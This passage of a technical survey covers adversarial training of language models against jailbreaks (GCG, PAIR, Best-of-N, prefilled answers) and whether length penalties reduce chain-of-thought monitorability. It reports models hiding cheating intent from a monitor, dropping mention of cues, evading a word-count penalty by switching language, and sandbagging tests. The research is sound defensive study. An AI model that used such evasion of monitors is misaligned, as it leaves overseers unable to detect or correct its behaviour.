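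They prove an upper limit on the error under attack, and this limit falls as the radius ε of the training attacks grows. Part of the reason is that a model that withstands larger embedding changes also withstands larger input changes. If a matrix W turns inputs into embeddings, changing an input by d changes its embedding by Wd. The length of Wd is at most the length of d times the largest singular value of W (the most that W can stretch a vector). A model that withstands every embedding change up to length ε therefore withstands every input change up to length ε divided by that singular value.

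The argument applies less directly to real text. Replacing one token with another usually moves the embedding much further than ε allows, so the training attacks rarely come close to an actual token swap. Lowering the upper limit on the error also doesn't guarantee a lower error.

In the theory, the limit is lowest when the singular values of the embedding matrix are neither very large nor very small, so Fu and Wang added the variance of these values to CAT's loss. They report a better balance of robustness and usefulness across six models and six attacks. The added term should take little compute, because finding the singular values of a 4,096 × 32,000 matrix takes on the order of 10^12 operations, about as many as a 7-billion-parameter model uses to read 100 tokens.

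Xhonneux and colleagues offer more direct evidence. Across models trained with different settings, they found a correlation of 0.99 between loss under embedding attacks and loss under GCG. However, the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that they calculated this from only four models.

### Attacking internal layers

Latent adversarial training (LAT), developed by Casper et al. (2024) and Sheshadri et al. (2024), perturbs the activations at a layer inside the network. Many different prompts can push a model into a similar internal state, so researchers hope that training against that state will protect the model from prompts nobody has thought of.

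LAT still needs several gradient steps for each example. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, estimate that an eight-step attack takes about two-thirds of LAT's compute. They reduced the compute in two ways:

- They ran the attack on a pruned copy of the model. The copy leaves out the 25 percent of MLP neurons that matter least, judged by each neuron's activation multiplied by its gradient.
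- They froze the original weights and trained only a low-rank correction to the activations of the last tokens at one layer. This correction has at most 0.02 percent as many parameters as the model.

The tests used classifiers that judge whether a film review is positive, so the results don't show whether the method helps a chat model refuse harmful requests. The table gives compute per training step and GCG's success rate.

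| Model | LAT, FLOP per step | LAT, GCG success | Low-rank method, FLOP per step | Low-rank method, GCG success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.67 × 10^14 | 2% | 1.40 × 10^14 | 15% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 6.6 × 10^13 | 10% | 3.9 × 10^13 | 26% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.9 × 10^13 | 14% | 2.0 × 10^13 | 33% |

The average saving is 29.6 percent, but it is only 16 percent for the largest model, where GCG's success rate rose from 2 to 15 percent. That saving doesn't seem worth the rise in successful attacks, since LAT already takes so little compute. The 57 to 74 percent reduction in peak memory may be more useful because it could let a developer train on a smaller GPU.

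Pruning further made the attack useless for training. When the copy left out half of the neurons, GCG's success rate against the smallest model rose to 89 percent. Leaving out a random 25 percent was just as harmful, with a success rate of 95 percent. An attack that takes less compute is useful for training only if the changes it finds also work on the full model.

### MixAT and WARDEN

Dékány and colleagues added some text attacks back into continuous training in 2025. Their method, MixAT, trains on both reworded harmful requests and altered embeddings. The rewording covers large changes in phrasing that a small embedding change cannot produce, and the gradient steps still take little compute. MixAT's running time is comparable to CAT's.

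Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, kept the attacks of CAT, CAPO and MixAT and changed how training combines the losses. An ordinary average gives every adversarial example equal weight, so a few successful attacks can disappear among many failed ones. Their method, WARDEN, replaces the average with:

λε + (λ + κ) × log E[exp(L / (λ + κ))]

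Each example's weight in the update is proportional to exp(L / (λ + κ)), where λ controls how strongly training favours hard examples and κ keeps the calculation stable. A third parameter, ε, limits how far the weights can move from equal.

Suppose a batch contains three examples with a loss of 1 and one with a loss of 3. The high-loss example gets 25 percent of the weight in an ordinary average, 33 percent if λ + κ = 5, and 71 percent if λ + κ = 1.

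WARDEN can learn λ along with the model or solve for the best value at every step. Either way, the extra arithmetic involves only a few numbers per batch, and Zhang and colleagues describe the total compute as comparable to that of the original methods. They tested on 40 HarmBench requests, with three kinds of jailbreak and a plain version of each request. The arrows in the table show the change after adding WARDEN. The first four rows give results from solving for λ at each step, and the last row gives results from learning it.

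| Base method | Model | Average attack success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPO | Mistral-7B | 44.1% → 20.6% | 97.5% → 95% |
| CAPO | Zephyr-7B | 22.6% → 12.1% | 97.5% → 47.5% |
| CAT | Mistral-7B | 10.0% → 5.8% | 100% → 95% |
| CAT | Llama-3-8B | 6.3% → 4.5% | 100% → 100% |
| MixAT | Llama-3-8B | 3.1% → 1.3% | 90% → 100% |

CAPO made Mistral much more robust, with little visible downside. Zephyr trained with CAPO, however, refused more than half of the harmless requests, so much of its robustness may be a general tendency to refuse.

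The smaller gains are hard to distinguish from variation between training runs. The published CAT version of Llama-3-8B had an average attack success rate of 1.3 percent, and the version Zhang and colleagues retrained from the public code had 6.3 percent. That difference is larger than the gain from WARDEN.

The retrained CAPO models also cast doubt on whether CAPO works across different models. Xhonneux and colleagues published CAPO settings only for Gemma and Phi. On Mistral, the retrained model still answered 67.5 percent of harmful requests without a jailbreak, compared with 80 percent for the original model.

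### Fail-closed alignment

The methods above search for a separate attack on each example. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, instead search for a weakness that many attacks share. Removing a single direction from a model's activations is often enough to stop it refusing, and all six jailbreaks they studied weakened this direction. They call such a model fail-open, because one failure makes it comply. Their training adds backup directions:

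1. Find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
2. Remove that direction, and all those found earlier, from the activations at every layer while the model reads harmful requests.
3. Train the model to refuse anyway, and keep its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.
4. Repeat, for ten rounds in total.

Step 2 applies the same kind of projection as the safety fine-tuning method OGPSA, but to activations instead of gradients. The added time is negligible, even with ten directions.

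Coalson and Hong compared the method with CAT and LAT on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They used 200 harmful requests, six jailbreaks and 50 harmless XSTest requests that sound dangerous. The table averages their results over the five models.

| Training | Six attacks, success | GCG success | PAIR success | XSTest requests answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 28.4% | 44.2% | 23.9% | 92.4% | 6.6 |
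| CAT | 4.5% | 6.0% | 17.7% | 46.4% | 5.6 |
| LAT | 2.1% | 2.0% | 9.3% | 61.2% | 5.9 |
| Fail-closed | 1.6% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 79.6% | 6.3 |

The new method's overall lead over LAT in robustness is not statistically significant (adjusted p = 0.051). Its advantage in answering harmless requests is larger, but that comparison favours the new method because its training data included 200 XSTest prompts other than those used in the evaluation.

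A test on Llama-3-8B supports the explanation for the robustness. After training, removing all ten directions raised the share of harmful answers only from 0 to 1 percent. When each round of training removed only the newest direction, removing all ten afterwards raised that share to 97 percent.

### Comparing the compute

Coalson and Hong report that their method uses about 5.5 times less compute than CAT and LAT, based on 2 forward and 2 backward passes per weight update instead of 11 of each. The next table compares the methods using two different measures from separate studies.

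| Method | Passes per adversarial update | FLOP per step, 8B classifier |
|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | about 2,570 | 3.75 × 10^15 |
| CAT | 22 | 1.85 × 10^14 |
| LAT | 22 | 1.67 × 10^14 |
| Low-rank method with pruned copy | not reported | 1.40 × 10^14 |
| Fail-closed | about 4 | not reported |

MixAT and WARDEN use about as much compute as CAT. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a version of R2D2 that refreshes a stored pool of attacks took about 20 times as much compute as CAT, and 4 to 5 times as much for the smaller models. How much compute continuous attacks save therefore depends heavily on how efficiently the developer runs the discrete ones.

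The 5.5-fold saving also shrinks over a whole run, because CAT needs 11 passes only for the examples it attacks, which are about one in eight. Fail-closed training goes through 9,700 examples ten times, with one forward and one backward pass each time, for a total of 194,000 passes. Xhonneux and colleagues' CAT run took 234,000. The fail-closed total leaves out the search for directions and the original model's predictions, so the two methods probably need similar amounts of compute.

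A shorter fail-closed training run may be enough. Training Gemma-2-2B on a quarter of the data reduced the average attack success rate from 40.9 percent to 2.2 percent, compared with 1.1 percent for the full run.

### Cheap attacks in training, strong attacks in use

Training on small embedding changes protects well against GCG but much less well against PAIR. In Coalson and Hong's tests, CAT reduced GCG's average success rate by 86 percent but PAIR's by only 26 percent. GCG adds tokens to a request but leaves it visible, while PAIR may rewrite the request as fiction, which probably takes it much further from anything CAT trained on.

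In one study, CAT raised the success rate of PAIR attacks on Llama-2-7B from 11 to 31 percent. Xhonneux and colleagues, using 40 prompts, had found a rate of zero both before and after CAT. The two studies may have configured PAIR differently, but their disagreement shows that a test this small is weak evidence.

A fair test also has to adapt the attack to the defended model. Coalson and Hong ran GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR separately against each model, so their results aren't due to reusing attacks built for another model. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that had succeeded on every request with the original Phi-3-mini, and it failed completely after the model was trained with CAT or CAPO. These are still general-purpose attacks. A harder test of fail-closed training would be an attack designed to suppress all the refusal directions at once.

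Attackers can also succeed through repeated attempts. In Best-of-N jailbreaking, a program tries thousands of random misspellings and changes of capitalisation until one works. After 7,200 attempts per request, it succeeded on 48 percent of requests to Gemma-2-2B trained with CAT, 10 percent with LAT and 12 percent with fail-closed training. On Llama-2-7B, the rates were 22 percent with CAT, 20 percent with LAT and 14 percent with fail-closed training.

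Fail-closed training can also leave a model vulnerable to attacks that supply the start of its answer. When Coalson and Hong began the defended Llama-3-8B's answers with 5 to 25 tokens of compliant text, the model gave harmful answers at least 83 percent of the time. The same attack succeeded at most 5.5 percent of the time on three of the other models.

The over-refusal results weaken the case for CAT in particular. It cut the share of borderline harmless requests that the models answered from 92 to 46 percent. Some of the models' resistance to attack must therefore come from refusing more requests that sound dangerous, whether or not they are harmful.

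None of these experiments used a model with more than 14 billion parameters, and Coalson and Hong left out reasoning models, whose refusals may work differently internally. Larger models can follow more complicated instructions, which gives an attacker more ways to disguise a request. Continuous training takes little enough compute to be practical to try on larger models, but testing them would still require strong attacks. In Coalson and Hong's project, generating jailbreaks took 80 percent of the roughly 5,200 GPU-hours used, while training took 6 percent.

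## Training models to reason in fewer tokens

Reasoning models use most of their inference compute writing the chain of thought. Training a model to write a shorter chain saves compute on every later request. But observers also read the chain to learn why a model gave its answer, and a shorter one could leave out the evidence they need.

### Why long reasoning takes so much compute

Inference compute grows at least in proportion to the number of tokens, and the attention portion roughly quadruples when the text doubles in length. Arora and Zanette (2025) also note in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* that longer text takes more memory, because the software stores intermediate results for every token it has already processed.

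Much of the text that reasoning models write adds little to their accuracy. *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that scored 83 percent on the mathematics test MATH500 and wrote 5,560 tokens per problem. *L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) reports that a non-reasoning Qwen model of the same size scored 73 percent on a similar test with 554 tokens, about a tenth as many.

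Shorter chains also save compute in RL, where halving the length of the answers roughly halves the compute for each training step.

### What a shorter chain might leave out

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why reading the chain of thought can reveal misbehaviour. The first, necessity, is that a long series of dependent steps has to pass through the text. Information in a transformer moves from earlier layers to later ones, and a late result can reach an early layer again only if the model writes it down as a token. The second, propensity, is that models tend to write down their reasons even when they could answer without doing so.

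A length penalty is mainly a risk to a model's propensity to write out reasoning that it could leave out. A model that needs 40 steps to solve a problem has to keep most of them, but it can drop a sentence saying that it chose an answer because the user seemed to want it. Korbak and colleagues warn that such a penalty might cause a model to skip important reasoning steps, but they did no experiments to test this.

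### A hard token budget

ThinkPrune, the method of Hou and colleagues, cuts off each answer after L tokens during RL:

reward = 1 if a correct answer appears within the first L tokens, otherwise 0

If L is 4,000, a response that would have reached the correct answer at token 5,000 gets no reward. A correct response of 500 tokens gets the same reward as one of 3,900, so the model has no incentive to shorten responses already within the limit. Hou and colleagues lowered L in stages, from 4,000 to 3,000 to 2,000, so that the model could adapt. The table gives averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

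| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.8% | 57.4% | 10,355 | 3,574 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 65.7% | 63.2% | 5,914 | 3,370 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.6% | 82.4% | 8,763 | 4,494 |

The first model had never been through RL, so the extra training probably improved its mathematics and masked some of the accuracy lost to shortening. The other two had already been through RL, and both lost accuracy. The averages also understate the loss on hard problems. On AIME 2024, the hardest of the four tests, QwQ-32B's accuracy dropped from 78.8 to 72.5 percent. The limit applied only in training, so the models still wrote well over 2,000 tokens on problems that required it.

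Shorter answers can soon save as much compute as the training used. Suppose each training step uses 128 problems with 16 answers of at most 4,000 tokens, and generation and updating together take 8 operations per parameter per token. QwQ-32B saves 4,269 tokens per problem, so it recovers the compute for one step after about 7,700 problems. It recovers the compute for 100 steps, the length of run Arora and Zanette used for a similar method, after roughly 770,000.

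### A target length in the prompt

Aggarwal and Welleck's method, L1, adds an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each prompt and rewards the model for following it:

reward = correct − α × |target − length|

The reward is correct − α × |target length − answer length|, where "correct" is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In training, α was 0.0003 and targets were sampled between 100 and 4,000 tokens. With a target of 1,000, a correct answer of 1,500 tokens gets a reward of 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. A correct answer of 400 tokens gets 0.82, so the reward also encourages padding short answers.

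A second version treats the target as a maximum:

reward = correct × clip(α × (target − length) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip function keeps the result between 0 and 1. A correct answer that just meets the limit earns 0.5, and a shorter one earns more. Because the reward falls gradually, a correct answer slightly over the limit still earns more than a wrong one.

On mathematics, the average answer length was within about 3 percent of the target. On subjects outside the training data, the error was 20 to 40 percent. With budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, the trained model scored 20 to 25 points higher than a model whose reasoning was cut off at the limit. The South Korean company Naver adopted both rewards for a commercial model. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 300 training steps with exact targets and about 100 with maximum lengths.

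### A reward relative to other answers

The developers of Kimi k1.5, a Chinese reasoning model, compared each answer with others to the same problem:

length term = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

reward = correct + β × length term

The shortest and longest lengths come from the same group of answers, and β sets the weight of the length term. If a group contains correct answers of 200, 500 and 800 tokens, their length terms are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. A wrong answer's length term can be negative but never positive, so a wrong answer of 200 tokens would get 0. This prevents the model from earning a reward by giving up early.

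This pressure continues however short the answers become, because the longest one still gets −0.5, and a gap of 10 tokens between the shortest and longest counts as much as a gap of 600. If the developer uses GRPO, the usual formula also divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When every answer in a group is correct, the weight β cancels out, so length has its full influence on the update even if β is small. The pressure towards brevity is therefore strongest on easy problems, which the model almost always solves.

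Arora and Zanette's version measures length against the mean and standard deviation for correct answers only:

reward = correct × (1 − α × σ((length − mean) / standard deviation))

The logistic function σ keeps the penalty between 0 and α. With α = 0.4, a correct answer of average length receives a reward of 0.8, and one a standard deviation longer receives 0.71. Since α is below 1, a correct answer always receives a higher reward than a wrong one. The method cut a 7-billion-parameter model's tokens by about half on school mathematics, 30 percent on MATH and 16 percent on AIME 2024, with little or no loss of accuracy.

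Some developers use length penalties only to stop reasoning from growing without limit. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes a penalty that is zero up to 12,000 tokens and reaches −1 at 14,000. In a run of 16,000 GPU-hours, it gave no better performance than interrupting the model's reasoning at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens. Such a penalty does not affect most chains of thought, so it creates much less incentive to omit anything from them.

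### How researchers measure faithfulness

A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Nobody can observe that process directly, so researchers often test whether the chain helps to predict the model's behaviour. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, used a measure called normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

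1. Show a second model, the predictor, a question and the first model's answer.
2. Ask the predictor how the first model will answer a similar question, such as one about a patient who differs only in genetic risk.
3. Repeat the test, this time also showing the first model's chain of thought for the original question.
4. Divide the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible.

As a formula:

NSG = (accuracy with chain − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

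For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, the chain raised the predictors' accuracy from 64.2 to 77.9 percent. This gain was 13.7 of a possible 35.8 points, or an NSG of 38 percent.

Inconsistent answers from the model limit this score. If the model answers "yes" to a question 60 percent of the time and "no" otherwise, no predictor can be right more than 60 percent of the time, however faithful the chain is. Lewis-Lim and colleagues estimated this upper limit by sampling ten answers to each question and finding the most common one.

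### How researchers measure monitorability

Monitorability concerns one chosen property of the model's behaviour. In the version Lewis-Lim et al. tested, the researcher adds a cue to the prompt, such as a claim that most colleagues favour answer A. Another language model, the monitor, then reads the chain of thought and judges whether the cue influenced the answer.

The difficulty in scoring the monitor is that a model may choose A without being influenced. Melody Guan and colleagues introduced a score called g-mean² in 2025 that allows for this. It starts with the effect of the cue:

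effect = P(A with cue) − P(A without cue)

share due to cue = effect / P(A with cue)

This share is a lower bound, and the monitor should flag at least that fraction of the A answers. Its adjusted true positive rate is:

TPR = min(1, share of A answers flagged / share due to cue)

The score also uses two true negative rates. TNR₀ is the share of answers without a cue that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged. TNR₁ is the same share for answers where the cue was present but the model did not choose A. The final score is:

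g-mean² = TPR × √(TNR₀ × TNR₁)

Suppose a model chooses A 20 percent of the time without the cue and 50 percent with it. The cue's effect is 0.3, so it accounts for at least 60 percent of the A answers given with the cue. A monitor that flags 45 percent of those A answers has a true positive rate of 0.45/0.6 = 0.75. If its true negative rates are 0.95 and 0.90, its score is 0.75 × 0.92 = 0.69. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0.

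A chain can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, it might state that the model followed its colleagues' opinion, even though the model's answers to similar questions are unpredictable.

### Faithfulness after training for shorter reasoning

Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three models with each of the three kinds of length pressure, using low-rank adapters and about 2,200 competition mathematics problems. They tested the L1 models with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which made 15 settings in total. The faithfulness tests covered seven decision tasks, such as predicting diabetes from a patient's record. The table gives the NSG for each setting.

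| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 32.7% | 29.8% | 38.4% |
| ThinkPrune | 29.0% | 29.6% | 38.5% |
| Group-relative reward | 23.0% | 33.1% | 29.7% |
| L1, 512 tokens | 24.6% | 30.6% | 21.5% |
| L1, 1,000 tokens | 24.3% | 26.4% | 21.3% |
| L1, 3,000 tokens | 26.4% | 25.3% | 20.3% |

NSG fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. Lower consistency explained more than half of the loss in 8 of those 11, assuming that the chain would otherwise have stayed equally informative. Across all 15, the change in NSG correlated strongly with the change in the model's consistency (0.87) and only weakly with the change in chain length (0.46). Shorter chains were not the main reason for the loss, and the group-relative reward raised Qwen3-8B's NSG while shortening its chains by 65 percent.

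On the diabetes task, for example, the original Olmo model answered "yes" for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and "no" for 99 percent of the others, and it gave glucose as the deciding factor in its chain of thought. After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it still gave glucose as the reason, but it answered "yes" in 91 percent of samples for diabetic patients, about half for prediabetic patients and a quarter for those with normal glucose. NSG on this task fell from 77 to 12 percent because the model no longer followed its stated reason reliably.

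Some of the damage probably comes from an unsuccessful use of L1. Olmo's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 92 percent to between 67 and 71 percent, and it wrote 1,200 to 1,400 tokens regardless of the target in the prompt. Aggarwal and Welleck's own model followed its targets much more closely. But reduced ability can't explain every case, because Qwen3-4B kept its mathematical accuracy after training with the group-relative reward and still lost almost 10 points of NSG.

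The chains also became less informative in one important case, when a small change to the question changes the answer. Even before training, reading the chain made predictors 2 to 3 points less accurate on such pairs of questions, because a chain that dismisses a factor leads them to expect that changing it won't matter. After training, the chains reduced accuracy by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings. They would therefore more often mislead an auditor looking for the feature that changes a decision.

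### Monitorability after the same training

Monitorability held up better. One test gave the model information about a user's opinions and checked whether its advice shifted to match them. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version on g-mean², even when its chains were up to 70 percent shorter. The shortest chains still began by summarising the user's views and relating the answer to them.

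The second test used 150 medical questions with a misleading cue, such as a claim about what most doctors diagnose. Scores fell by 0.1 or less for most of the trained models. With L1 and a target of 512 tokens, scores fell by more than 0.2 for all three models, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

The monitor missed the cue's influence for a different reason in each model. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the cue, and the share of cued answers that appeared to ignore it rose from 6 to 40 percent. Qwen3-4B kept mentioning the cue but presented it as agreement with a clinical argument in 37 percent of cases, up from 11 percent. This kind of omission is harder to notice because the model still mentions the cue.

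Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that the loss of monitorability depended more on how far training had shortened a model's chains of thought than on their final length. Olmo trained with the 512-token target wrote longer chains than Qwen3-8B trained with ThinkPrune, but Olmo scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. Compression is probably only part of the explanation. On a general knowledge test, Qwen3-4B averaged 490 tokens with the group-relative reward and 399 with the 512-token target, a small difference compared with the difference in monitorability.

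The 512-token target also reduced accuracy on MATH500 by 20 to 24 points, so a developer would have good reason to reject it even without considering oversight. ThinkPrune and the group-relative reward achieved most of the same token savings while keeping accuracy within about 2 points. The evidence suggests that these two methods save many tokens with a small loss of monitorability.

A model can score high and still behave worse than before. The group-relative reward made Olmo more susceptible to claims about common diagnoses, raising the effect of such claims on its answers from 25 to 39 percentage points. Its susceptibility to users' opinions barely changed.

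### Why other studies disagree

Matt MacDermott and colleagues reported in December 2025 that a penalty on the number of words had no consistent effect on monitorability. Some models learned to avoid the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. Chinese is normally written without spaces between words, so a program that counts words by looking for spaces would find very few. Switching toChinese does not necessarily save compute, which depends on the number of tokens.

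In early 2026, two researchers found that length penalties made models' reasoning more likely to disclose what influenced their answers. They trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter model with Arora and Zanette's length-penalizing reward, then gave the models 5,000 multiple-choice questions with hints such as a professor's opinion. Among answers that switched to the hinted option, the share whose chain of thought treated the hint as a reason rose as the penalty shortened the chains. In the most compressed model, the chains were about 15 percent of their original length.

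A length penalty appeared to lower openness when the chains were searched for words such as "professor", but to raise it when a language model was asked whether the answer depended on the hint. The keyword search counts a chain as open if it mentions the professor's view and then rejects it, even if the model goes on to choose the professor's answer. Moving the hint within the prompt also changed the rates considerably.

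The researchers called their measure faithfulness, but it is much closer to what Lewis-Lim and colleagues call monitorability, so it doesn't contradict the drop in NSG. Unlike g-mean², it leaves out false alarms and counts every switch to the hinted answer as an effect of the hint, although some answers would have changed between samples anyway.

The form of the penalty may explain much of the remaining conflict. The early-2026 experiments set the penalty by comparing correct answers with each other. In the later tests, a similar group-relative reward did little harm to monitorability, which fell sharply only when the prompt demanded a very short chain of thought. Both projects used small models trained on mathematics, where a correct solution rarely involves anything a model might conceal. Penalising length could have different effects on tasks where models can cheat.

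The early-2026 work also found that when asked to move one part of a program and return the complete code, the most compressed model often left out later parts that needed no changes. A language model monitoring the chain of thought could not predict these omissions. On a separate task, counting the spelling errors in a long text, accuracy fell from 94 to 84 percent, partly because the model began checking whole paragraphs instead of individual words.

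### Aligned, orthogonal and in-conflict rewards

In *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict* (March 2026), Max Kaufmann and colleagues propose a way to predict such effects before training. They divide the reward into two parts. One depends only on the final output and determines what the model has to work out. The other depends only on the text of the chain of thought and determines what the model may write while working it out.

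| Relation between the rewards | Meaning | Example of a reward on the chain | Predicted monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Text that scores well requires reasoning that also improves the output | Reward for valid steps | Improves |
| Orthogonal | Some text scores well and also describes the reasoning accurately | Reward for writing in capital letters | Stays the same |
| In conflict | Text that scores well can't describe the reasoning the output requires | Penalty for mentioning a cheat that earns a high score | Falls |

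The framework assumes that the chain of thought starts out informative, which Korbak and colleagues argue is usually true for hard tasks. Whether a length penalty creates a conflict depends on how much the model has to write.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested a length penalty on a task in which the model must track every flip in a series of coin flips and report the final state. The penalty applies when the chain of thought exceeds a set length. Suppose there are 20 flips and the model normally writes eight tokens for each, such as a short sentence about which side is up, for a total of 160 tokens. A limit of 40 leaves two tokens per flip, enough for a letter and a separator. The model can still do the task, but a reader who sees only a row of letters may not know that they refer to coins.

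In their experiment, the model began using ambiguous abbreviations when trained with in-conflict rewards, and monitorability fell sharply. Monitorability stayed high with orthogonal and aligned rewards, and a second task about inserting backdoors into code showed the same pattern. In-conflict rewards were also harder for models to learn, which may explain why weak or short training sometimes leaves the chain of thought readable.

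The framework fits the sycophancy results well. A model needs only one sentence to admit that a user's opinion mattered, so it can do so under almost any length target. The framework also plausibly explains the medical results, where moderate shortening did little harm and the tightest target did more.

Other results fit the framework less well. Olmo's chains of over a thousand tokens were long enough to mention the medical cue, so lack of space does not explain its low score. Orthogonal rewards should leave openness unchanged, but it rose in the early-2026 experiments. The framework also makes no prediction about consistency, which caused most of the loss in faithfulness. It is most useful for identifying severe conflicts in advance, such as a limit too short for the steps a task requires. It can't yet predict how much a particular penalty will change a model that has enough tokens to explain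 its reasoning.

None of these experiments tested models on long tasks with tools, where undetected misbehaviour could do the most harm. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tried a benchmark in which agents pursue hidden goals, but even models with 32 billion parameters couldn't complete its tasks reliably enough to be evaluated.

### Reasoning in activations

A model can save more tokens through latent reasoning, which uses activation vectors instead of text. Normally, the model uses the last layer's activation vector to choose one token, and the next step starts from that token's embedding, so most of the information in the vector is lost. In latent reasoning, the model passes the vector, or something computed from it, directly to further processing.

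Researchers have tried two main designs. Hao and colleagues (2024) fed the model's final activations back in as input for its next step. Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a model that runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. In both designs, a result computed late in one pass can influence further reasoning without first being turned into a token.

The compute saved depends on the design. A step that feeds activations back through the whole model takes about as much arithmetic as writing a token, or about 2 operations per parameter. If 50 such steps replace 500 tokens of text, the model saves about 90 percent of the compute for reasoning. Repeating layers increases the compute per token. Suppose a model with P parameters runs half of them once and the other half eight times. Each token then takes 0.5 × 2P + 0.5 × 8 × 2P = 9P operations instead of 2P, so the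 design saves compute only if it shortens the text to less than about 22 percent of its former length.

Training can also be slower than these counts suggest. The model can process a written chain of thought in parallel because the training data already contains all the tokens. The data doesn't contain latent steps, and each step depends on the result of the one before, so the processors have to calculate them in order. This increases GPU-hours even when the total arithmetic is similar.

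Korbak and colleagues warn that models with latent reasoning might not need to express any of their thoughts in words. A length penalty can make a model less likely to explain itself, but a transformer still has to write down the intermediate results of a sufficiently long calculation. Latent reasoning removes that need without any training pressure to hide something, so a developer could not fix the problem by choosing a better reward.

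Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers weigh this loss before adopting a new architecture and publish their reasons if they deploy one. They also suggest research into hybrid designs that do some reasoning in activations and keep some of it visible. If a developer keeps written reasoning for this reason, the monitorability tax is the compute that the latent design would have saved.

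## Compute spent on keeping training open to oversight

A developer can forgo the compute savings of latent reasoning to keep training open to oversight. It can also use a smaller model that reasons for longer, run monitors over a model's activity during training, or pause a run until researchers understand what went wrong. Some of these measures use more compute, while others mainly take time or sacrifice a useful training signal.

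### Smaller models that reason for longer

A larger model does more arithmetic for every token, so more of its reasoning can take place in its activations, where a monitor reading the text can't see it. OpenAI studied this effect in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). It trained a family of models spanning two orders of magnitude in pretraining compute, then gave each one RL on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. It ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model thinks before answering.

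OpenAI measured capability as the average pass rate on tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics and programming, and monitorability with g-mean² across 13 evaluations. In general, a developer who planned to run a large model at low effort could instead run a smaller one at high effort. The smaller model could be about as capable and easier to monitor.

OpenAI describes the lost capability as small, but the post gives no figure for either part of this monitorability tax, the capability or the extra inference compute. Invented numbers show how the two are related:

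| Model | Tokens per answer | Compute per answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion parameters, low effort | 1,000 | 2 × 10^14 FLOP | 70% |
| 10 billion parameters, high effort | 20,000 | 4 × 10^14 FLOP | 70% |
| 100 billion parameters, more effort | 2,000 | 4 × 10^14 FLOP | 73% |

The smaller model needs twice as much compute to match the large model's accuracy, and it is 3 points less accurate when both use the same compute.

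The smaller model also takes less compute to pretrain. On 10 trillion tokens, the 6PT rule gives a saving of 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP, enough for the extra reasoning in 27 billion answers. But a developer gets this saving only by not training the large model, and the smaller model may never match the large one at high effort.

Users would also wait longer, and OpenAI left waiting time out of its comparison. Even if the smaller model wrote each token five times as fast, its answer would take four times as long. The company trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was noticeably off the trend in monitorability. It also tested capability on the same kinds of tasks it used for RL, so the trade-off could differ for other work.

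### Monitorability during RL

RL could make a chain of thought less informative even when nobody scores its text. For example, if some lines of reasoning often lead to low-scoring answers, the model may learn to avoid writing them. OpenAI measured monitorability over two of its frontier RL runs and found that it rose in the early steps and then changed little. The company says that much larger runs could still reduce it.

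One test of whether a monitor could detect sandbagging (deliberately performing badly) did appear to show a decline late in a frontier run. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, traced the decline to chance. For each problem, they sampled 30 answers with a cue intended to cause sandbagging and 30 without it, then kept the problems on which the cue seemed to have an effect. Late in the run, the cue had almost no real effect, but about half of the problems would still show a positive effect by chance. The test kept those problems, so the monitor lost points for missing sandbagging that hadn't happened.

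The team now uses 18 of each set of 30 answers to check whether the effect is large enough to count, and the other 12 to score the monitor. From about step 600 of that run, fewer than 10 percent of the problems pass the check, so the team considers the score too unreliable to report. The correction removes the evidence of a decline but doesn't show that sandbagging stayed detectable.

Measuring monitorability this way requires 60 answers per problem. For a test with 1,000 problems, generating the answers takes about as much arithmetic as seven RL steps with 2,048 answers each.

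### Keeping the chain of thought out of the reward

If a monitor can spot bad reasoning, a developer might want to penalise that reasoning in training. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on a reasoning model that cheated on coding tasks. The model often wrote down its plan to cheat, so a second model reading the chain of thought caught much of the cheating. When the researchers added a penalty for such reasoning, the model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating, which made the monitor much less useful.

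Guan and colleagues write that OpenAI aims to avoid strong optimisation pressure directly on chains of thought. Under the company's September 2026 guidelines for RL, the automated graders that score a model's work should not see its step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

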